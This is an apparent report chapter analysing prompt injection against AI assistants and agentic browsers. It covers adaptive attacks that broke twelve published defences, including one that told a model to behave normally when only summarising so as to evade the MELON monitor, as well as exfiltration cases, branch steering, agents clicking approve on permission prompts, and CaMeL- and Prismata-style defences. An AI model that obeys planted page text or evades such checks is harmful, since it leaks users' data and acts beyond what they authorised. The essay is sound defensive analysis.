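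Gray Swan ran the external test with safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions in early 2026 and covering coding, tool use and computer use. Averaged over scenarios, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra's internal failure rate held and the attempts were independent, the chance over 15 attempts would be about 3%. The external figure is higher, perhaps because the attacks or scenarios were harder, or because Astra had trained against GPT-Red but not against Gray Swan's competitors.

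Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% can't be used to rank the two models, even though both figures come from Gray Swan benchmarks that allow 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in the comparison with Opus 5 and 27.0% in OpenAI's system card, and the same model should have got roughly the same result if the conditions had matched.

OpenAI also built a browsing task in which the agent finds a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. The company kept revising the scenario to make failures more likely. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

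Other developers publish less. VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents lists no injection benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models, and Google does not appear to have published a rate for its newer Gemini 4 Argon. For Meta's openly available Llama models, the comparison lists only AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks. The evidence that well-trained models resist injection comes mostly from two companies reporting on their own products, and it provides little information about assistants that run on another developer's model.

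### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

The main evidence against trusting low attack success rates comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences with attacks suited to each. Before this, the reported attack success rates for most of them were near zero. Two of the 12 mainly concern jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules, and the others concern prompt injection.

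All the attacks repeated a cycle of proposing candidate texts, scoring how well they worked, selecting the best, and using the results to write the next batch. They did this in four ways. One used the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. Another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, a third evolved texts through mutation and selection, and the last relied on more than 500 people in an online competition.

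Defences that only changed the prompt did badly. Spotlighting uses delimiters to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the evolving attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful text presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task, so repeating the user's request did not stop it.

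Training against existing attacks worked no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the evolving attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against StruQ, which also relies on training, the attacker tried to make the model produce a fixed phrase and succeeded in every case.

Nasr and colleagues also tested four classifiers, including Google's commercial Model Armor. The attacker, which could see each classifier's verdict and confidence score, succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, and a classifier strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text. The team still considers classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks.

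The defence MELON runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If both runs call the same tool, the call probably came from the page and not from the user. The evolving attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about how the defence worked. Given a description of it, the attacker learned to write text instructing the model to behave normally when it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

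People did at least as well as the automated methods. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the evolving attack succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. OpenAI later found the opposite with GPT-Red. Together, the results suggest that testers need both people and automated attacks.

Nasr and colleagues' results show that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is almost no guide to how a defence will perform against an attacker who can revise those attacks. The results don't show that every model is equally easy to hijack. Most of the defences were research methods added to existing models, and the study predates the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026. The team also gave the attackers ample computing power, because it was testing whether each defence could fail, not how much work that would take.

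### What the developers answer

Several of the study's authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the companies' documents accept much of its criticism. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that weak attacks reveal little about a system's susceptibility. Google optimises its test injections and then tries them on many conversation histories, so an attack has to work without depending on what the user has said. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes running adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of the model.

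The developers can also point to an exception in the study itself. Nasr and colleagues note that, in earlier research on image recognition, training produced real robustness when the attacks were optimised inside the training loop. GPT-Red follows that principle by training attackers and defenders together. But Nasr and colleagues limit the benefit to the kinds of attack explored in training, and an outsider can try other kinds.

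In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, who thinks automated testing can catch obvious failures but leaves the underlying problem in place. He wants clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI hopes to make attacks so difficult and costly that the real risk falls, which is a more modest aim than a complete fix.

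How much that helps depends on attackers' resources. Someone who posts a forum comment can't see a classifier's confidence score or read OpenAI's private record of the agent's reasoning, but attackers can often practise on a copy of the agent. OpenAI let GPT-Red refine its attack against a simulated agent before using it on a real AI-run vending machine, built by Andon Labs, in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

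## The case that the assistant's powers, not the page, decide the danger

The vending machine in OpenAI's office offered an expensive item for 50 cents because its software let the AI choose that price. A minimum price set in ordinary code would have blocked the offer, no matter how thoroughly GPT-Red had misled the model. People who think the danger lies in an assistant's powers favor this kind of protection. They assume that some injections will succeed and try to limit what the attacker gains. In terms of the four conditions, they assume the model always obeys and try to keep the resulting act from having an effect.

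Limits on an assistant's powers are attractive because they don't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection. An attack can't make a model send an email if the model has no means of sending one.

OpenAI compares an assistant to a customer support worker who can hand out refunds. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and some may make threats. The employer expects the worker to be fooled now and then, so its software caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to put the same controls on an assistant that a person in its position would have.

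### Sources, sinks and the lethal trifecta

OpenAI takes the terms "source" (a way to influence the assistant) and "sink" (a capability that becomes dangerous under that influence) from traditional security engineering. Whether a capability is a sink depends on the context. For example, following a link is a sink if the address contains private information, but may otherwise be harmless.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three ingredients that together create a risk of data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds, and recommends removing one of the ingredients altogether. Outside communication is generally the easiest to remove, and vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by blocking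 it. People who combine tools from different makers can bring all three ingredients back together without noticing, and then no single vendor can protect them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
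- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it also covers an agent that can delete files or spend money but can't send anything out.

Meta gives the example of an email agent. It could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could send new messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. For a research assistant that browses widely, Meta suggests a browser with no logged-in accounts.

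Meta also allows an agent's powers to change during a session. For example, the agent can read the web first, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The planted instruction is still in the context, but the agent can no longer send stolen data out. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in which, by the time the agent first reads untrusted content, a monitor outside the model has revoked every tool an injection could misuse. The agent gets those tools back only in a new session.

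### The same instruction in three assistants

Suppose a page of hotel reviews contains an instruction to collect the user's personal details and send them to a stranger, and the model obeys it.

An assistant that can only summarise receives the page and the user's request and returns text. It holds no private data beyond the request, and it can't open anything else. An injected prompt can spoil the summary, and perhaps put a malicious link in it, but it can't steal the user's email. Few popular assistants are this limited. A chat assistant that remembers past conversations and can open links has all three of Willison's ingredients, even if the user only wants a summary.

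An injection can do far more damage when the assistant has access to email. Willison (2026) describes an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI that came to light in January. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injection in one message made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's Google Form. Superhuman treated the report as a high-priority incident and fixed the problem. A web page could carry the same instruction to any assistant that reads both web pages and email.

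An agentic browser with logged-in accounts can reach whatever its user can reach. Each account gives it private data to read and usually a way to act, such as posting a message or buying something. This is how a Reddit comment could lead Comet to give away a user's account. The sites offer little protection because the agent is logged in as the user. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

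### Seven agentic browsers

Agentic browsers differ greatly in their powers. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven of them at the University of Washington in January and February 2026 to find out what a malicious page could do if an injection worked, and in particular whether it could use the agent to get around the same-origin policy.

The main example involves an iframe, a frame that displays one web page inside another. The user visits the attacker's page, which contains a frame from another site, and asks the agent for a summary. The attacker has put an instruction on the page for the agent to include the frame's contents in the summary and type it into a form, which sends it to the attacker. The browser would normally stop the attacker's page from reading the frame, but the agent reads it and copies out the contents.

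This theft requires an agent that can read frames from other sites and type into pages, as well as an injection that works. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT operates the browser:

| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | With permission | With permission |
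| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |

Four of the seven browsers therefore had the powers the attack needs, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. There, the outer page stole from the frame and the frame stole from the outer page. Theft by the frame matters more in practice, because many sensitive sites refuse to appear inside other people's pages, while advertisements often appear in frames on other people's pages.

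The evidence from the last column is weak. The researchers tested whether an agent would follow a page's instructions by asking it to follow them, so the page had authority that an attacker would normally have to gain by deception. Gemini, Claude and Comet still refused, but a more sophisticated injection might have worked. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a full end-to-end injection.

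The first two columns are better evidence for the view that powers decide the danger. When the user presses a summary button, Firefox sends its model the text of the outer page, with no indication that frames exist. An injection could ruin the summary, but the model couldn't type anything into the page. Claude for Chrome, by contrast, can run its own JavaScript inside pages and read a password that the screen shows only as dots. If an injection succeeds, the attacker gets those powers too.

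The browsers are hard to rank by safety. Edge ignored frames and couldn't act on pages, but it was the only browser that freely read the user's other open tabs across different sites. Most of the others needed the user's permission to do this or couldn't do it.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Google has moved in this direction with Agent Origin Sets, which are meant to limit Gemini in Chrome to sites related to the current task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it's unclear how Google decides which sites are related, or whether malicious text could influence the decision. Anthropic blocks its extension from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Restrictions like these can also block tasks a user may well want done, such as comparing two bank statements or copying an address from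 an email into a form.

### How OpenAI checks a link

An attacker can steal data through an assistant that can open links, even if it can't send emails or fill in forms. When a browser requests a page, it sends the site the page's full address, which sites commonly log. Suppose a user has mentioned her email address to ChatGPT and then asks about a web page. The page contains an instruction to load an image from the attacker's site, using a web address that ends with her email address. If ChatGPT follows the instruction, the attacker can read her email address in the site's log. The user may notice nothing, since the image may load in the background and ChatGPT's answer needn't contain anything private.

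OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why letting the assistant open only well-known sites is not enough. A redirect on a respectable site can forward the request to the attacker, as with the bing.com links that Tenable found. Strict lists also produce many false alarms, which can teach people to click through warnings without thinking.

Data can leak through a trusted site without any redirect. By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send data only to a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own service for developers. Willison reports that the security firm PromptArmor had the agent upload a user's files to that service under the attacker's account. Anyone could open an account there and collect the files an agent uploaded to it.

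OpenAI's check therefore looks at the exact address and ignores the site's reputation:

1. The agent is about to load an address automatically.
2. The software looks for that exact address in an index of public web pages. A crawler builds the index by scanning the web, as a search engine does, without access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
3. If the address is in the index, the agent loads it.
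4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. The page then opens only if the user chooses to open it.

The address in the example would fail, because nobody had published a link ending in that user's email address before the attack. The crawler has no access to the conversation, so an address it has already found is unlikely to contain the conversation's secrets.

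The agent can still leak information through which address it opens. If an attacker has N pages in the index and can see which one the agent opens, a single visit can convey up to log₂ N bits. With 1,024 pages, that is 10 bits, enough to identify one entry in a list of 1,024. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that OpenAI acknowledges this kind of leak. Rehberger, who writes the blog, suggests storing pages for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session, so that an attacker learns less from repeated visits. He still considers the check a significant improvement, but warns that every team at OpenAI has to remember to use it, and recalls that an earlier version was missing from the company's macOS and iOS apps.

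A similar leak affected Claude's chat application. Its fetch tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. This prevented Claude from writing a secret into an address of its own, but in July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul used the links to get around the restriction. Paul's site presented Claude with a series of links, and the ones Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem, then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

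OpenAI promises only that its check will keep an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web address itself. It does not promise that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in general. An injection that passes the check can still change the agent's answer or use another of the agent's powers.

### Deciding what to do before reading the page

Software can also limit an injection by making the assistant plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two models. According to *SPA* (2026), a privileged model translates the user's request into a program, and a quarantined model reads tool outputs such as web pages but has no authority to change the program.

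Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the starting time of a concert on a web page and email it to her friend Sam. A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. The privileged model, which never sees the page, writes a program to fetch the page, extract the starting time, look up Sam's address in the user's contacts and send him the time.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the page.
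3. The quarantined model reads the page and returns a starting time.
4. The interpreter checks the email against a security policy before sending it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL labels data by its origin and applies the policy to each use of a tool. A policy could, for instance, forbid sending a private file to an address that came from a web page.

If the concert page contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the attack fails because the program has no step that opens the inbox and the quarantined model can't add one. As in a parameterised query, the software fixes the command before the untrusted text arrives. But unlike a database, which only looks up the value it receives, the quarantined model has to interpret the page and could return the wrong time.

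Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, therefore distinguish control flow, the actions a program takes and their order, from data flow, the movement of values into those actions. Separating the models protects the control flow, but an attacker may still corrupt the data. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) likewise notes that, however instructions are separated from data, an agent that obeys nothing on a page can still take a poisoned value from it. CaMeL's policies are meant to catch some of these values.

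CaMeL did well on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks also used to test several defences in the previous section. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), it was substantially more secure than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or restricting the available tools, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. But AgentDojo gives agents tools with clear names and fields, such as one that sends an email with a recipient, subject and body, while a browser agent mostly has clicks and keystrokes. A browser agent also has to look at each page to decide what to do next, and CaMeL doesn't let the planner do that.

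Foerster and colleagues adapted the design by having the planner write a complete plan with branches for everything it expects to encounter. During the task, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter uses the answers to choose a branch. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. With these protections, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

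The separation also left room for an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A plan for almost any website will include a step for closing cookie banners. An attacker can exploit this step, without adding any action to the plan, by putting a fake banner in an advertisement. When the quarantined model finds the banner, the interpreter clicks on it and the browser goes to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues had left out CaMeL's data policies because they have little to check when the action is only a click at some point on the screen.

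Later work suggests the loss of performance isn't inevitable. *Secure-CUA* (2026) isolates what an agent observes and treats each action as an explicit transaction. Over 6,000 runs in WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of shops, forums and other sites, it performed almost as well as an unprotected agent and substantially better than a version of CaMeL.

### Restricting parts of a page

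Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prismata* that the same click command on a shopping site might buy a bow tie, reply to a review or open an advertisement. A security system has to read the page to know what a click will do, but the page contains the attacker's text. They call this the web entanglement problem.

Prismata, a system from Berkeley, sits between the browser and the agent. Browsers store a page as a tree in which each button belongs to a section, that section belongs to a larger one, and so on up to the root. To decide whether the user's task requires a button, Prismata shows a model only that button and its path to the root. A malicious review lower down the page usually isn't on the path to the account settings, so it can't influence the decision about them.

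1. A policy model reads the user's task, but not the page, and decides which kinds of content the agent needs. The kinds are the site's own content, text from other users, listings from outside sellers, and external content such as advertisements.
2. A labelling model works down the tree one layer at a time and decides who wrote each part before it sees what is inside. If it finds a heading such as "Reviews", it labels everything underneath as user content without reading further.
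3. Another model, the action gate, judges from its path whether each button, link or field falls within the task.
4. Ordinary code removes the content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest of the untrusted content read-only. It also rejects any click on an element that the agent has no permission to use.

Each element e receives the lower of the two permissions:

permission(e) = min(permission from the action gate, permission from the labels)

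An attacker must therefore defeat both checks to give the agent more power over an element than it should have. The planted text must be on the path to that element, with no earlier sign that untrusted content is coming.

Villa and colleagues looked for this situation in 5,664 saved pages, using language models to help label them. Of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, 1,086 had something clickable or editable beneath them in the tree, and 94 of those had no warning sign above. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, and following one shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. That left 15 cases, or 0.017% of all the untrusted pieces.

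They then tested Prismata in WebArena against three kinds of malicious pop-up. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content, for example by clicking on it. Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. The agent also finished 23.0% of its tasks while under attack, up from 4.5%, because the pop-ups no longer distracted it. With no attack under way, task success fell from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. The extra model calls raised the estimated cost of 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62.

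In a smaller test, adaptive versions of the attacks succeeded 65–100% of the time without Prismata and never with it. These are strong results, but they come from the system's own designers and mostly concern pop-ups. Nasr and colleagues broke other defences, many of which had also kept attack success rates near zero in earlier tests. Prismata has an advantage over most of those because ordinary code does the final blocking, but its labels still come from language models. It also handles only text, so it can't block an instruction inside an image.

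### Harm without a dangerous capability

If a user asks an agent to buy the best-reviewed bow tie, Prismata would not stop a fake review from persuading the agent to buy a worse one. The agent has to read the reviews to do the task, and it already has permission to buy. Villa and colleagues leave defence against such attacks to the model's judgement and to the sites that host the reviews.

A misleading summary requires even less power, because the user carries out the harmful act. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing site that imitates a bank and lists a false telephone number. An agent may recognise the site as a fake but save the number in its memory, then repeat it later when the user asks how to reach the bank. This can happen without a planted instruction or any access to the user's account. Meta counts misinformation among the lower-consequence results of injection,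 which its rule doesn't try to prevent. But a user who rings a fraudster instead of the bank could lose as much money as one whose agent paid the fraudster directly.

Limiting an assistant's powers also often means asking the user to confirm actions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point to earlier research which found that people don't reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent permission requests make them less careful. Meta accepts that users may confirm blindly, yet its rule relies on human approval, or an equally reliable check, for agents that have all three properties. The safety of the agents that can do the most damage may therefore depend on users who have grown careless about approving requests.

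The wording of the confirmation box can help. When OpenAI's Safe Url requires confirmation, it shows the user the information that would leave the conversation. A user who sees that her home address would be sent to an unfamiliar site can judge that specific risk, which a general warning wouldn't let her do.

Sometimes an agent approves a permission request that no person has read. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) concerns injected page text that makes browser agents authorise access that wasn't part of the user's task. An agent that can click any button on a page can also click the one that grants permission. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend reserving some sensitive actions for real users, for example through a part of the interface that the agent can't operate.

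Developers also have to know which powers are dangerous, which is harder than it looks. Microsoft let its office agent, Copilot Cowork, send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that even emails sent only to the user could expose the user's files, because they could contain images from outside sites. When the user opened one, loading the image could send the attacker a link for downloading the files. Similarly, a list of approved payees stops an agent from paying a thief but still lets it pay the electricity bill twice.

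Training has the same difficulty with attacks nobody has thought of. But once developers find a dangerous power, they can often remove it with a fixed rule, as Anthropic did when it stopped Claude's fetch tool from following links on fetched pages. Rewording the planted instruction won't reopen that route, although the attacker can look for another one.

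## Does false or slanted page content count as injection?

A fake review can persuade an agent to buy a worse bow tie without containing any instructions. The review supports the claim that any web page can be a "manipulation vector", since that term covers every page that misleads an assistant. Prompt injection is narrower because it requires the assistant to obey text on the page as an instruction, so the review doesn't support the claim that any page can be an injection channel.

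Real cases range from plain error to hijacking:

1. A page states a false fact. Lily Ray, a search consultant, asked the AI search engine Perplexity for industry news and read about a Google update called "Perspectives", supposedly released in September 2025. As she recounts in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, Google had released no such update. Perplexity's two sources were agency blogs whose articles she identifies as AI-generated.
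2. Someone writes a page so that assistants will cite it. A software company might publish a list of the ten best accounting programs and put its own at the top. Marketers call this kind of work generative engine optimisation, or GEO.
3. Text on a page tells the model to recommend a product, whatever the reviews say.
4. Text on a page tells the model to act, as the Reddit comment told Comet to fetch a login code.

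The harm doesn't necessarily increase in this order. A wrong dose on a medical page could hurt someone far more than an instruction to praise a camera.

### A reader who takes no orders

One way to find the boundary is to ask whether a page would have the same effect on a reader who weighs its claims as evidence but takes no orders from it. She might well believe the Perspectives update is real, since two sites describe it. She might buy the accounting program if she didn't notice who wrote the list. But a line telling her to recommend a camera wouldn't raise her opinion of the camera, and a comment telling her to post a login code on Reddit would only make her suspect that somebody was stealing login codes. The boundary therefore falls between pages written to be cited and pages that tell the model what to recommend.

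Whether a page contains commands is a poor test of whether it is an injection. An installation manual consists almost entirely of commands, but an agent that follows one because its user asked it to install the program is using the manual as evidence of how to do so. An attacker can also use statements instead of commands. The email attack that OpenAI published includes a statement that the assistant already has full authorisation to process employees' details. A model that acted on this would be doing more than believing a lie, because a stranger's message is very poor evidence of what the user has authorised, and a reader who treated it as evidence would check with the user. Similarly, a page that is good evidence about hotels can be worthless as evidence of what the assistant is supposed to do.

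### A camera and a hot dog contest

In December 2024 the Guardian tested ChatGPT's search function. According to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, the newspaper made a website that looked like a product review page and asked ChatGPT about a camera on it. ChatGPT's answers matched the fake reviews, so it believed the page. In other tests, the page contained hidden instructions to rate the product only positively, and ChatGPT obeyed them despite negative ratings on the page.

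The Star (2025) notes that hidden text can also be extensive praise for a product. A model swayed by this praise has treated it as evidence about the product, so by the evidence test this isn't injection, although the site's owner is clearly cheating. These reports of the Guardian's test don't include the number of attempts, and OpenAI has replaced the models several times since. The test shows that ChatGPT would obey hidden text in 2024, but it is weak evidence of what ChatGPT does now.

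The BBC's Thomas Germain ran a simpler test in February 2026. He spent 20 minutes writing an article on his personal website, ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited an invented championship in South Dakota. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above search results) and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, while Claude was not.

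Germain's article contained no instruction to an assistant, although headlines called this hacking. Three products relied on the article as a source. This was easy because the topic was obscure. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's figures for searches on it are a flat line. A person who looked the subject up would have found the same lone article, but might have suspected a joke.

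Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had also invented some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's summary named them. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take his hot dog title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the assistant still named Germain. He thinks the main reason is that his BBC report and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC report said it was false. The assistant seems to have counted sources without properly checking what they said, whereas a model can obey an injected instruction that appears on only one page.

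Google has since treated the problem as spam. *AI-чатботи легко обманути*, an article from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, reports that Google's rules now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, and that offending sites can lose their ranking or disappear from search results. Researchers were still able to repeat the trick with other invented facts after the change.

### Getting a page into the answer

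Germain tested a few products with jokes. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten AI search platforms, six of them Chinese, more systematically. They collected 17,211 citations to learn which sites each platform tends to cite. Then they opened ordinary accounts on some of those sites and posted about a made-up concept, using distinctive names, phrases and numbers that they could recognise in the platforms' answers. Eight of the ten platforms cited the posts within seven days. The team excluded prompt injection from the study and wrote the posts as normal evidence, so this is another case of platforms believing a source.

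On five matched pairs of topics with little competition, the team's articles were cited sooner when posted on a platform's preferred sites than elsewhere. The most successful of the less preferred sites needed 20 posts to be cited, and a WordPress site that the team hosted itself had no citations after a week, even with 40 posts. This seems inconsistent with Germain's success on his own website, though search engines may have already trusted a BBC journalist's site more than a new one. Southern (2026) adds in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that topics other than the invented concept mostly failed to get into the AI tools' answers.

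Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO company $14 to promote an invented research topic. The company published 13 posts across five sites, and within an hour one AI search platform had cited one of them and repeated the distinctive details. A single purchase can't establish a success rate, but it shows that people already sell this service.

An attacker can also add text to a page that assistants already read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that search widely and write long reports. With as few as 13 words added to one page, the agents retrieved the attacker's content in 57–76% of runs on a topic and cited it in 38–51% of reports. Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit*, explains that Zhang's team altered the text on its way to the agent and posted nothing on Reddit. One short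 advertisement in a discussion of food near Austin got a restaurant recommended, and another promoted a dating app that doesn't exist.

Those insertions were closer to advertising than to commands. Antipov says they worked because models often judge text more by how closely it resembles the question than by how reliable its source is. The method also bypassed Reddit's moderators, who might have deleted the comments, so the rates apply only to text that has survived on the page. Removing all user-written content from the results stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

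Assistants are less likely to repeat false claims when they can find plenty of accurate material. For *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse. Journalists have presumably written many rebuttals of Russian state propaganda, but nobody had rebutted the claims about a hot dog contest.

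### Persuasion against commands

Experiments on product rankings compare persuasion with something closer to a command. In Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, a language model received a list of up to ten products with descriptions and put them in order. The researchers changed one product's description, using each of 15 methods in turn, and measured how far it rose:

gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of products − 1)

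A product that moves from last to first scores 1, and in a list of ten a gain of 0.1 is a little less than one place. They also asked a second model, the judge, whether each description was trying to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They set its threshold so that it flagged 6% of the unaltered descriptions. Four of the methods show the pattern, here with Llama-3.1-8B doing the ranking:

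| Method | Change to the description | Average gain | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank | Adds machine-optimised text, which can end in a direct instruction | 0.031 | 100% |
| Authoritative | Rewrites it in a more confident tone | 0.083 | 10% |
| Content Improvement | Rewrites it using several styles at once | 0.125 | 31% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | Adds sales copy refined by repeatedly querying the ranker | 0.179 | 60% |

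Persuasive writing worked better than StealthRank and was harder to catch, but this doesn't show that commands in general are weak. The StealthRank example that Nimase and colleagues print is mostly garbled, and StealthRank had optimised its text for a different ranking prompt. A clear sentence in plain English might have done better. The gains also depend heavily on the set-up. One set of StealthRank texts scored 0.25 under StealthRank's own evaluation script and 0.05 under the shared one.

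Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, report much larger effects than those found on GEO-Bench. They took the last of ten products from an Amazon search, added text to its listing, and revised the text until the model's ranking came close to the one they wanted. With the best strategy, the product ranked first in 80.3% of cases on average across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3, all models from 2025 or earlier. Without the added text, it essentially never ranked first. Tailoring the text to each model probably explains part of the difference.

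Some of Jin and colleagues' text imitated a customer who had bought the product and compared it with others. That is false evidence, and it would influence many human shoppers too. Other text argued for the product step by step, in a way designed to resemble the model's own reasoning. This is harder to classify, because Ye and colleagues found that models can be much more likely to obey planted text when it imitates their reasoning. A model that mistook a seller's argument for its own thinking would be doing more than believing a source. A change in ranking can't show whether the model made that mistake or simply believed the text.

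A model that promotes a product because its description sounds confident is weighing evidence badly. *SCI-Defense* (2026) attributes this weakness to the way such models process the whole of each listing, including its rhetoric, when ranking. Better judgement would help here, but a rule against following instructions from pages wouldn't.

### ChatGPhish

Andi Ahmeti of the security company Permiso disclosed a case on May 29, 2026 that falls on both sides of the boundary. *ChatGPhish* describes how an attacker adds a small amount of text to a web page and waits for someone to ask ChatGPT for a summary:

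1. ChatGPT reads the page and writes a summary that includes the attacker's links or images in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text.
2. The software that displays the answer turns the links into clickable ones, which look like part of ChatGPT's own reply.
3. It also loads the images automatically from the attacker's server. This reveals the user's IP address, some details of the browser and the time at which ChatGPT produced the answer.

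The attacker could use this to show a fake security alert or a QR code leading to a phishing site. An image address fixed in advance can't contain anything from the conversation, so the automatic leak is smaller than in the attacks that OpenAI's link check is meant to stop. The greater danger is that a user who trusts ChatGPT will click. According to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026), The Register, a technology news site, reproduced the behaviour on the day it was disclosed.

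According to Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026), the added text resembles an instruction and steers what goes into the summary. If ChatGPT includes a link because it followed that text as an instruction, this is injection. But a faithful summary may also contain links. If a page simply listed a fraudulent support address and ChatGPT repeated it, the model would have treated a false claim as true, not followed an instruction. The display software would make the link clickable in either case. Ordinary code loads the images, so that step doesn't depend on the model accepting a claim or following an instruction.

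Ahmeti said in TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally* that the issue "was not fundamentally a model problem, it was a trust boundary problem". That seems right as a guide to fixing it, because OpenAI could stop the display software from loading outside images, or mark links that came from the page, without making the model any better at ignoring instructions.

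### How the definition changes the verdict

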